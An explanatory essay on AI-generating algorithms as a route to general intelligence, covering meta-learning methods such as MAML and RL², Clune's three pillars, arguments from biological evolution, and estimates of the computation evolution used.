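# AI-Generating Algorithms as a Route to General Intelligence

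## What an AI-generating algorithm is and why one was proposed

An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is an algorithm for producing general artificial intelligence by learning the parts of an intelligent system that researchers would otherwise design. These parts are the architecture of a neural network (its units and how they connect), the rule by which the network learns, and the tasks or simulated worlds in which it learns. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, named the idea and argued for it in *AI-GAs* (2019). He uses "general AI" loosely to mean AI about as smart as people or smarter, and declines to define it further.

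He proposed this approach as an alternative to what he saw as the usual one, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and trust that somebody will eventually combine them. His alternative builds on the idea of an algorithm that learns how to learn.

### Two loops of learning

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. In ordinary training, a program repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure, called gradient descent, finds the weights, but people choose everything else, including the shape of the network, the size of the adjustments (the learning rate), the starting weights and the examples.

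Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, one network learns one task. The slower outer loop changes some part of how the inner loop learns, then keeps or extends the change depending on how well the inner loop performs.

A learner with a single weight w can show the mechanism. It predicts y = w × x, and each task is a straight line with its own slope s. The learner is given one point on the line, at x = 1, so its error is (w − s)². One step of gradient descent replaces w with w − 2α(w − s), where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the gap between w and s. If w starts at 0 and the line has slope 9, one step moves w to 1.8, which is still 7.2 short.

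Now take ten such tasks, with slopes between 6 and 10 that average 8. The outer loop gives each task a copy of the learner, lets each copy take its one step, and averages the remaining errors. It then calculates how that average would change if every copy had started from a slightly different w, and shifts the shared starting point to reduce it. With an outer step size of 0.5, the start moves from 0 to 5.12, then to 6.96, and settles at 8. Suppose an eleventh task, not used to find this starting point, has a slope of 9. One step from the new start leads to 8.2, leaving a gap of 0.8, compared with 7.2 from the old start. The inner loop still uses the same rule and the same single data point, so the improvement comes from the new start.

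The outer loop could have adjusted the learning rate instead. In this toy problem, α = 0.5 closes the whole gap in one step from any starting weight, because the data have no noise and there is only one weight. Real problems have no such setting, so people spend a lot of effort tuning learning rates by hand.

Clune sorts the research on learning to learn into two families, and they differ in how much of the inner loop the outer loop gets to decide. The better-known member of the first family is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. It is the worked example at full size. Write θ for all the starting weights of a network and Lᵢ for its error on task i. The inner loop takes a step (or a few) of ordinary gradient descent,

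θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

and the outer loop looks for the θ that makes the sum of the errors Lᵢ(θᵢ′) small. The error in the outer loop is the error after the inner step, on fresh examples from the same task. Improving θ therefore means differentiating through the learning step itself, a gradient of a gradient.

In the toy example, ordinary training on all ten lines pooled together would also have ended up at w = 8, so the outer loop did no better than averaging. Finn and colleagues chose a problem where the two methods give different results. Each task was a sine wave with its own height (0.1 to 5.0) and phase, and a small network had to recover the wave from 5, 10 or 20 points. Ordinary pretraining on many such waves fails because the same input requires different outputs in different tasks. The network trained with MAML could adapt from 5 points, and even when all the points lay in one half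 of the input range, it predicted the other half roughly correctly. The outer loop had found a starting point that already captured the periodic shape and needed only small adjustments to fit each wave.

MAML's gain on photographs was moderate. In a standard test, a network is given one example each of five unfamiliar kinds of object and must then sort new pictures among the five, so guessing scores 20%. MAML reached 48.7%, compared with 28.9% for a network that was pretrained and then fine-tuned, and 43.6% for matching networks, which other researchers had designed specifically for such tests. When Finn and colleagues left out the second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, accuracy barely changed (48.1%).

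MAML's inner loop still uses gradient descent, a learning rule designed by people. In the second family of methods, that rule is learned too. The learner is a recurrent network, which feeds part of its activity back into itself and so carries memory from step to step. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) presented the same design at about the same time. Both applied it to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards rather than correct answers. At each step the network receives its current observation, its last action and the reward that followed. Its memory lasts throughout a task and is reset when a new one begins. The outer loop is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that slowly adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over the agent's whole time on a task. The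 weights stay fixed within a task, so any improvement there comes entirely from changes in the network's activity, which follow a learning algorithm produced by the outer loop rather than written by a person.

Both teams tested this on bandit problems, in which a player faces a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown odds, and must divide a fixed number of pulls between trying the machines out and playing the best one so far. Statisticians have studied these problems for decades and have excellent solutions. With 5 machines and 100 pulls, the network of Duan and colleagues collected 78.7 on average, against 78.3 for the Gittins index (a calculation that is optimal under idealized conditions) and 49.9 for pulling at random. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it collected less than the index, 438.9 to 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins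 index directly, and it matched the index. So the network could represent the better algorithm, but the outer loop had failed to find it. Wang and colleagues froze their network's weights after 20,000 training episodes, and the network still learned within each new problem. When they withheld the reward from its input, it did no better than chance.

They also pointed out that a learned algorithm can exploit structure in its tasks that hand-designed algorithms miss. If the odds of two slot machines are linked, so that one pays with probability p and the other with 1 − p, every pull of one gives information about both. The usual bandit algorithms ignore this, and adapting them takes expert analysis of each new case. An outer loop that trains on linked machines can learn the link from experience. However, a learned learner suits the tasks it was trained on, and somebody has to choose those tasks.

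### Earlier versions of the idea

These ideas did not begin with deep learning. Clune cites Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, or at least the work that followed from it. The thesis starts from the claim that no small set of fixed algorithms can capture learning. It describes a system that would treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, with more than one level of such improvement. According to the abstract, the computers of the day were clearly too weak for the most ambitious part of the plan.

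Schmidhuber's later history of the subject, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020), lists what he and his students tried next. A recurrent network from 1992 could in principle read and rewrite its own weights. The Gödel machine, from 2003, was a design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. PowerPlay, from 2011, invented new tasks for itself. Other groups had also worked on the recurrent design. Wang and colleagues trace theirs to Sepp Hochreiter's 2001 work, and cite Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell's 1990 work on networks that learn while their weights stay fixed.

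Schmidhuber reserves "true" meta-learning for systems that can modify their own learning code in any computable way. A learned starting point for a fixed gradient rule would presumably not qualify. Clune uses the term more broadly, for any outer loop that produces a better learner, and this broader sense has become the usual one. His 2019 contribution was more a research program than a new mechanism. He combined lines of work that different communities had pursued separately into a single route to general AI, and argued that it might be the faster route.

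### The manual path and its second phase

Clune calls the existing approach the manual path and divides it into two phases. In the first, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence. A typical machine learning paper introduces or refines one block, such as a type of layer, a form of memory, a method of exploration, or an optimizer (the formula that turns gradients into weight changes). Clune's list of blocks, which he calls very partial, has nearly sixty entries. Nobody knows how many are missing, or which variant of each is the right one.

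In the second phase, somebody has to combine the blocks into a working mind. Clune thinks that researchers rarely mention this phase and that it may be the harder of the two. If each of 58 components came in only three variants, there would be 3⁵⁸ ways to choose among them, or nearly 5 × 10²⁷, even before deciding how to connect them. Engineers never search such a space exhaustively, but Clune argues that they can't choose each component separately either, because the components interact. A version of one module may work well with some modules and badly with others, so an early choice can turn out wrong much later. And if a machine made of a hundred interacting parts fails, and each part is a trained network that is hard to inspect, it may be very difficult to tell which part to change.

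He could point to a few successful combinations of around six to thirteen components, but these were rare, and even their makers could not measure what each component contributed in every configuration. The second phase also faces a sociological obstacle. Scientists are rewarded for working in small teams that publish several papers a year, but this phase might need a very large group committed to one machine for years, as in the Apollo program. In 2019 even DeepMind and OpenAI, which had the money and the stated aim, worked mostly in smaller teams on separate projects.

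Clune acknowledges that his argument depends on the number of necessary parts being large. The manual path might need only a few, just as physicists have sometimes replaced a complicated theory with a simpler one. He adds that he would consider a system that learned everything from a few basic principles closer to an AI-GA than to manual engineering. That distinction is convenient for his thesis, and it invites the criticism that the thesis is too vague to be proven wrong.

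### Three pillars

Research toward an AI-GA would, on Clune's account, rest on three pillars.

The first is learning architectures. An outer loop proposes network designs, trains them or estimates how well they would train, and uses the results to propose better ones. Clune expects such a search to find building blocks such as convolution (applying the same small filter at every position of an image), skip connections (which let signals bypass some layers) and the gated units that help recurrent networks remember, or to find something better. He notes that animal brains have many different modules wired together in particular ways, rather than a uniform mesh of neurons, and he doubts that people could design anything like that by hand.

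The second pillar is learning the learning algorithms, which covers both families of meta-learning. The outer loop would produce learners that optimize, plan and regularize (avoid merely memorizing their examples) in their own way, instead of using existing methods such as the optimizer Adam. Clune even includes theory of mind, the ability to model what others think, in this pillar. He also argues that the choice of what he calls the learner's materials affects what the outer loop can find. In a standard recurrent network, for example, only the activity changes during the learner's lifetime, but other networks can be built with connections that change with use.

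The third pillar is generating effective learning environments. An environment is whatever a learner learns from, such as a set of labelled images, a simulated obstacle course or a whole virtual world, together with the reward that defines success in it. This pillar includes self-play, curricula that get harder as the learner improves, and interaction among many agents. It addresses a problem that already arose in the bandit experiments. With meta-learning, researchers no longer have to design the learning algorithm, but they have to design the tasks it learns on. For a general intelligence that job would be enormous, because they would have to find the right tasks and the right order for them, which probably depends on what the learner can already do.

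Clune does not insist on the boundaries between the pillars. The ability to rotate or rescale an image internally, for instance, could come from a special module in the architecture, a recurrent network could learn it without one, or an environment could make it necessary for success. He cares that at least one pillar could plausibly supply each item on the list. He judged the third pillar to be the least studied and the hardest, and knew of no work that tried to combine the three. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls research on generating environments very sparse, but it cites the same work for this claim as for the three pillars.

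### Why the learned route might win

Clune's first reason is historical. Researchers tend to start by programming a machine's behavior directly. When that proves too hard, they program some components and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. Eventually, with enough data and computing power, they let the machine learn the whole task, and the learned version works better.

Computer vision is his clearest case. Until about 2012, the strongest systems applied a learning algorithm to features that people had designed, such as SIFT and HOG, which summarize a patch of an image by counting the directions of the edges in it. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with 60 million parameters that learned its features from the images themselves. A version of it won that year's ImageNet competition, in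 which programs assign photographs to a thousand categories. The team in second place had used hand-designed features, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account of the contest, calls this a turning point. The winning error rate (the share of images for which none of a program's five guesses is right) fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), which compares learned features with SIFT, reports that learned features had by then overtaken handcrafted ones in basically all the important recognition tasks.

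This is good evidence that learned features beat designed ones, but weaker evidence for the rest of Clune's thesis. The winners after 2012 all learned their features, so the further fall from 16.4% to 2.25% owes a great deal to better architectures, and people designed the ones that won (GoogLeNet, ResNet, SENet). Manual design of architectures therefore worked very well over those five years, in combination with learned features. Clune's reply is that automation later reaches the higher levels of design too. By 2019 automated search had produced the best architecture on ImageNet, and he expected the same to happen to the other parts of machine learning. He may be right to extrapolate from one level to the next, but the history of SIFT is not enough to show that he is.

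The second reason is that the approach has worked once. Darwinian evolution, a simple and unintelligent process, produced the human mind, so at least one algorithm can generate general intelligence. No comparable proof exists for the manual path. Evolution is an extremely wasteful outer loop, but the animals it produced can learn from a handful of examples. Clune expects an AI-GA to divide the work in the same way, with an inefficient outer loop producing efficient learners. He calls the amount of computation evolution used unfathomable, and how much of it an engineer could avoid is a separate question.

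Clune's third reason also concerns computation and draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers who treat the available computing power as fixed can improve a program only by adding knowledge to it, which helps for a while. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, the supply of computation grows massively, and search and learning do better because they can make use of it. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers found the losing approach satisfying. His examples are chess, where deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried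 to capture human understanding of the game; Go, where the same thing happened twenty years later with self-play added; speech recognition, where statistical methods beat those built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract; and vision.

Clune argues that an AI-GA is the kind of method that Sutton's bitter lesson favours. It needs extraordinary amounts of computation, but it could use any new supply at once, without waiting for a human insight. Sutton similarly concludes that researchers should build in only methods for finding and capturing the world's complexity, not their own discoveries about it. But the lesson does not favour AI-GAs alone. A very large network with a hand-designed architecture and optimizer, trained on a great deal of data, also makes good use of more computation. Sutton counts modern vision networks among the successful methods, and he notes that they still use convolution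 and certain invariances, which are human ideas. The lesson is an argument against hand-coding the contents of a mind, but Clune and supporters of the manual path disagree about whether it also applies to hand-designing the learner.

The last, practical reason is that a small team can start work now on an algorithm that might, with enough computing power, produce general AI. On the manual path, nobody can begin the decisive phase until most of the blocks exist, and that phase may then require an effort on the scale of the Apollo program. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a small team that can start may not be able to finish. Clune and his co-founders evidently thought the idea needed more than a university budget. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he recently co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to pursue what he now calls either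 AI-generating algorithms or self-improving AI. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million to build self-improving AI* quotes the company's announcement, which calls AI that improves itself by open-ended algorithms the "fastest path to superintelligence". According to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, investors valued the company at $4.65 billion in May 2026.

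### Two ways to generate environments

Because so much depends on the third pillar, Clune distinguishes two ways of building it. In the target-task approach, the researcher names a skill, and the algorithm generates training environments that make a learner good at it. He and his colleagues had tried this with generative teaching networks. One network, the teacher, produces artificial training images with labels. A new student network trains on these images and is then tested on real handwritten digits. Because every step is differentiable, the outer loop can trace the student's errors back through its entire training and adjust the teacher. The resulting images look nothing like digits to people, but student networks learned from them four times faster than from real ones.

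Clune considers this practical when the learner is already fairly close to the skill, and close to hopeless when the target is general intelligence. One would first have to define and measure intelligence, and even a perfect IQ test would provide no guidance early on. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, whose work on search without objectives shaped much of Clune's thinking, ask the reader to imagine breeding bacteria for their IQ scores. Every bacterium would score zero, and so would every slightly better one, for the very long time it took to reach something like a child's mind. Where a score does provide guidance, it is often misleading, because the steps that raise it at first lead to a dead end. Clune's example is the microwave oven, which came out of research on radar. Nobody would have arrived at it by rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster each year.

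The open-ended approach therefore has no target. The algorithm keeps generating new environments along with agents that can cope with them, and each solution creates further problems. In nature, for example, gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, which in turn created one for the microbes that live inside them. If general intelligence emerged, it would be as the solution to an environment that the process had reached by a path no one could have planned. Clune trusts that people would recognize it when they saw it. He argues that self-play falls short, despite its success at Go, because the game stays the same while the opponent improves without limit, so an agent will never learn to drive or write poetry by playing it.

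The generator needs some measure of which new environments are worth keeping, and Clune says he does not know what it should be. A process that follows its own course may also end up far from anything people care about. He suggests giving the generator access to the internet so that it could make tasks from real images, videos and textbooks, which would tie the resulting intelligence to the human world.

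Open-endedness and AI-GAs are also separate ideas, although they often appear together. An AI-GA whose target was passing the Turing test would stop once it succeeded, and an open-ended algorithm could compose new music forever without ever producing a mind.

### What Clune concedes

The paper is cautious, and not entirely consistent, about how the two paths compare. In the abstract, Clune calls them roughly equally promising. Later he says that on balance he expects the AI-GA path to reach general intelligence first, with high uncertainty, and near the end he denies that his main aim is to show that either path is faster. His firm claim is that the field was investing too little in the AI-GA path.

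He grants that the manual path makes better use of limited computation. He expects it to produce the more capable and useful systems in the near to middle term, just as SIFT and HOG were the better choice before 2012. The AI-GA path might need more computation than will be available in time. He writes that his confidence in it would rise greatly if vastly more computing power appeared tomorrow. His forecast therefore depends largely on hardware and on how far researchers can reduce the computation needed to do what evolution did.

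People would still choose some of an AI-GA's building blocks: perhaps that the learners are neural networks, that certain neurons can regulate learning in others, that there are populations of agents in separate niches, and that an agent that does well in one niche may move to another. Clune hypothesizes that this list will be shorter than the manual path's and that its items will be easier to find and combine. He gives no count for an AI-GA to compare with the nearly sixty for the manual path, so this remains a conjecture, and most of the comparison between the two paths depends on it.

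Clune argues that even someone who gives the AI-GA path only a 1% to 5% chance of producing general AI first should want the field to spend a matching share of its money on it. When he wrote, billions were going to the alternatives and very little to AI-GAs. Matching money to probability is a rule of thumb that suits neglected areas where the first few researchers find the most. That is plausible here, though Clune does not try to demonstrate it. His case also depends on the benefits of getting general AI sooner this way outweighing the dangers. He concludes that they do, although he considers the dangers greater than on the manual path. He would want both paths explored whichever succeeded first, because a machine produced by an AI-GA might be as hard to understand as a brain, and building one piece by piece is a way of understanding it.

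Despite the comparison with Darwin, Clune asks readers not to call this an evolutionary approach, because the outer loop can be any method that improves learners based on their results. Evolutionary algorithms, which mutate candidates and select the best, are one option. MAML uses gradients in its outer loop, the recurrent bandit players were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials to choose the next one, might also work. His other reason is that many machine learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods, and he did not want them to dismiss the idea because of its name.

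## Biological evolution as proof that the approach can work

Clune's argument from evolution, that the approach has already worked once, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution, a simple process with no understanding of what it was making, produced human intelligence.
2. A computer can run an abstraction of that process, meaning a simplified version that keeps whatever made it work.
3. So some algorithm that a computer can run would produce general intelligence.

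The first premise is as well established as anything in biology. The second is harder to judge, because we know only that evolution produced intelligence with all of Earth's chemistry, weather and parasites. Any part left out of an artificial version may have mattered, and Clune concedes that nobody knows all the key ingredients or how best to abstract them. The argument therefore shows that intelligence can be generated this way, but not that we could get enough computing power to do it. Clune's practical aim is to build an AI-GA without needing a planet-sized computer.

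The fact that evolution produced human intelligence also gives some support to the manual path. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people achieved it through engineering rather than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that are often conflated. The first is that if blind search could find intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that fast enough computers will let engineers repeat the search itself. Clune's case is closer to the second. But both arguments depend on the inference that because evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not very hard for evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom show that this does not follow.

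### Why one success says little about the odds

They ask the reader to compare two possible universes. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with something as intelligent as people. In the second, workable designs are so rare that evolution finds one on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both universes, an observation selection effect means that everyone who considers the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, because the other planets have no one who could consider it.

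Even if evolution produces intelligence extremely rarely, its one success on Earth is enough to prove that the approach can work. But estimates of the computation required may then be too low. A computer that replayed the Earth's history once would almost certainly stop short of a human mind, so an engineer would have to simulate a vast number of planets.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Under one rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers of their kind. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Someone who finds herself in one of the first ten rooms was certain to be there on heads and had only a 1% chance of it on tails, so she should put the probability of heads at 100/101. Under this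 rule, the fact that intelligence evolved here is no evidence of how easily it evolves, because all observers find that it evolved. The rule does allow inferences about traits that observers could do without. If echolocation arises either on every planet with observers or on 1% of them, finding bats on this one favors the first hypothesis by 100 to 1.

Under a second rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. This rule favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily over the hypothesis that it rarely evolves by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which outweighs any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to settling an empirical question with almost no empirical evidence. They also note that the rule makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers, as long as one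 initially gave that any probability above zero. Readers who reject the rule have to look at the fossil record instead.

### Clever animals and the timing of evolution

The first rule allows intelligence that evolved outside the human line as evidence, since nothing guaranteed that observers would find any. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose line split from the human one about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, pass the mirror test. Getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain therefore can't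 have needed extraordinary luck, or it would not have happened several times.

That still leaves room for luck at earlier and later stages. Nervous systems arose only once, so the common ancestor may already have had some improbable feature that every later brain relied on. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is weak evidence of difficulty, since the first species to get there tends to occupy the niche and drive its rivals extinct. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that does not extend further, much as a chess program does not extend to other problems. In a set of slides, Shulman reduces the possibilities to three: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or the step up from crows and chimpanzees is hard, or the common ancestor had an unusually extensible brain and selection effects hide how lucky that was.

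The timing of evolution on Earth slightly limits how many hard steps, meaning steps unlikely to happen in the time available, intelligence could have required. Suppose burglars each have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Among them, the very hard locks all seem to have taken about the same time, and the time left at the end is about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next. Earth's habitable period lasts roughly 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. The chance of completing n hard steps within a given time grows as that time to the power n, so with seven hard steps only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. This rules out hundreds of hard steps. The model also implies that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. But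 it still allows a single step to be arbitrarily hard, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude only that the record gives the evolutionary argument moderate support.

### Counting evolution's computation

Even if intelligence evolves easily, the search may cost too much. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate in a 2020 report that forecast when AI would transform the world. She used six comparisons with biology to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system. One of them, the evolution anchor, adds up everything that animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation, which goes like this:

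- The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds.
- About 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment, and the average one was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm.
- A nematode's nervous system does the equivalent of about 10⁴ arithmetic operations per second.

All the worms together therefore perform 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ operations over 10¹⁶ seconds. Large brains barely affect the total. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ operations per second each perform 7 × 10²⁴ per second, somewhat less than the worms, and there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of that time. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10% in her forecast and treated it as roughly an upper bound.

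Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead of worms. They took 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. If simulating each neuron takes one operation per second, as in the crudest models, the rate equals Cotra's. Cotra's figure is at the low end, because a simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million, which would raise the total over a billion years to 10⁴⁴ or 10⁴⁷ operations. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that replaying those billion years in one year would take a machine doing between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though their inputs seem to give about 10³⁴ at the bottom. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10¹⁶ operations per second.

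In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collect alternatives to Cotra's estimate. Ege Erdil calculated how much computation physics would allow with the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, then cut the result by many orders of magnitude because organisms work nowhere near the physical limit. He arrived at 10⁴⁵ operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt assumed instead that living things turn energy into computation about as efficiently as a human body does, and got 2 × 10⁴⁰. Their result is close to Cotra's despite the very different method, which is mildly reassuring, though both estimates depend on loose guesses about what counts as an operation in a nervous system.

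For comparison, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations each. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, this includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training, although a commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more. 10⁴¹ operations would be enough for 10¹⁵ training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers took 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, a 10¹⁵-fold speedup would take about a century.

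Cotra's estimate also omits the environment the animals lived in. Sempere objects that neurons fire in response to something, so a simulation has to compute that too, just as a program learning Go needs a board. He could not say how large the error was. The game Minecraft runs on hardware that does about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, so running one copy for all of evolutionary time would take 5 × 10²⁷ operations, a trivial addition. But one copy serves one player or a few. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own world of that quality, the environments would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations, tens of millions of times more than the brains. At the far extreme, a blogger whom Ahuja and Schmidt cite proposed simulating every relevant atom and got 10⁶⁰ operations, while allowing just one operation per atom per second, which is surely too few.

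| What the estimate covers | Operations | Training runs of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Solar energy, converted as efficiently as a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| All nervous systems (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁵ |
| Solar energy, with Erdil's cuts | 10⁴⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| All nervous systems, with Erdil's largest correction for selection effects | 10⁴⁷ | 10²¹ |
| A Minecraft-sized world for every animal | 5 × 10⁴⁸ | 5 × 10²² |
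| Every relevant atom | 10⁶⁰ | 10³⁴ |

The bottom rows probably matter least. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment that copies nature most closely is the best one for evolving intelligence, and one made for the purpose could be simpler and better at producing it. Erdil argues that the correction for selection effects is zero if the abilities that matter all appeared in the last 10 million years, too recently to include a hard step.

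### What a designer could save

Clune proposes to use far less compute than any of these estimates. He predicts that researchers will work out what role environments played in evolution, and that a good abstraction of that role will reduce the compute needed by orders of magnitude. Getting from Cotra's figure to a training run of today's size would require a reduction of about fifteen orders of magnitude.

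Evolution was a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Natural selection favors intelligence only where it helps animals leave more offspring. Brains use energy and delay maturity, and a short-lived animal has little time to benefit from learning. Much selection acted instead on the contest between immune systems and parasites. Lethal mutations kept recurring because evolution keeps no record of past failures, and lineages got stuck on designs that an engineer would notice and abandon. A designer can also set tests of steadily increasing difficulty, which nothing in natural selection ensures.

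Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ already excludes some of the work an engineer could skip. She starts her count at the first neuron, which leaves out the evolution of the chemistry by which cells get energy. That may have been most of evolution's work, and an engineer with a power supply need not repeat it.

The most promising ways to reduce the computation are to simulate less of each animal's life and to simulate fewer animals. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that testing an animal's competence would take far fewer operations than simulating its brain from birth to death. If a ten-thousandth of a lifetime were enough, the computation would fall by four orders of magnitude. Reducing the population might save more. Nobody knows whether evolution needed 10²¹ animals at a time, but if a billion would have done nearly as well, the computation would fall by another twelve orders of magnitude.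 Together, these two reductions would close the whole gap, but both are guesses, and a smaller population might well take longer to evolve anything useful.

Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for estimating the savings and wrote that, for all anyone knew, they could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Subtracted from Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude leaves the equivalent of ten billion of today's training runs, and a saving of 10 leaves a hundred thousand. A saving of 25 leaves 10¹⁶ operations, which the 2012 supercomputer could do in one second. That is implausibly few, but Shulman and Bostrom had in mind a range that extended far above Cotra's figure. The argument from evolution is therefore compatible with an AI-GA being nearly feasible now and with it being out of reach for the rest of the century.

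Experiments could narrow this. Epoch AI, a research group, measures progress in ordinary AI software by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same capability. Researchers could test outer loops the same way, by choosing a fixed level of skill, running the search with and without a proposed ingredient, and comparing the computation used. Clune's candidates include rewarding new kinds of behavior, keeping the best solution of each kind instead of a single overall winner, and letting a solution developed for one niche replace the one in another. He cites cases where search for novelty solved problems that direct search could not. These cases are encouraging, but they don't yield a ratio, because the direct search never finishes. The important question is whether the saving grows as the tasks get harder, since a constant tenfold saving would do little against a factor of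 10¹⁵.

The progress of AI since 2020 is indirect evidence at best. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, and that her forecast centered on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Machines have become very capable with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. But people designed their architectures and training methods, and they learned from text that already contains what people had worked out. Their success suggests that 10⁴¹ is far too high an estimate of the computation needed for advanced AI in general, but it is much weaker evidence about the computation needed by an outer loop that has to find the learner itself.

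### Would the outer loop do the designing?

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and the brain, raises an objection that cheaper computing would only partly answer. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) argues against a scenario with three parts: people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one; the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people cannot tell how the inner one learns by looking at it; and the inner algorithm, once found, is the general intelligence and runs without further help from the outer one. Byrnes thinks any two of these may well come true together, but not all three. He does expect outer loops to tune settings such as learning rates and numbers of layers inside a learner that people designed.

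He prefers to compare the genome to the source code of a learning program, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult mind to the trained model. In this comparison, the engineers who write the code take the place of evolution.

His main reason is that automated search works best for algorithms that need little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it runs in milliseconds and has to recognize trucks from every side. Learning algorithms, however, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rest on a few simple principles that people can discover. This argument directly challenges Clune's extrapolation from computer vision to learning algorithms.

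Slow learning limits how much design the outer loop can do. A child takes years to develop a common-sense understanding of the world, and Byrnes assumes that an early artificial learner would need at least weeks or months. If it takes one month, an outer loop can complete 120 rounds in ten years. If each round tests 1,000 candidates in parallel and keeps only the best, it gains about 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000), for a total of about 1,200 bits. That is plenty for choosing settings but very little for inventing an unfamiliar kind of mind. Programmers would also have looked at the results and started fixing things themselves long before the ten years were up.

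Byrnes adds that a learner found by searching over the weights of a large network would also run more slowly than one designed by people. The search can find any algorithm in principle, but that algorithm has to be built from the network's own operations, mostly matrix multiplication. If the learner needs to sort a list or look something up in memory, it will do so in a roundabout way, perhaps many orders of magnitude slower than ordinary code. Human designers who knew what the learner needed would use the chip's memory directly.

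One of the good replies in the comments beneath the essay is that Byrnes had ignored the relevant research, including Clune's paper and a 2021 project by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Byrnes answered that the search had supplied a formula of at most 104 bits, to be used within what he guessed were many thousands of lines of human code, and that its designers had made sure beforehand that the search could express known methods. He seems to be right about that example.

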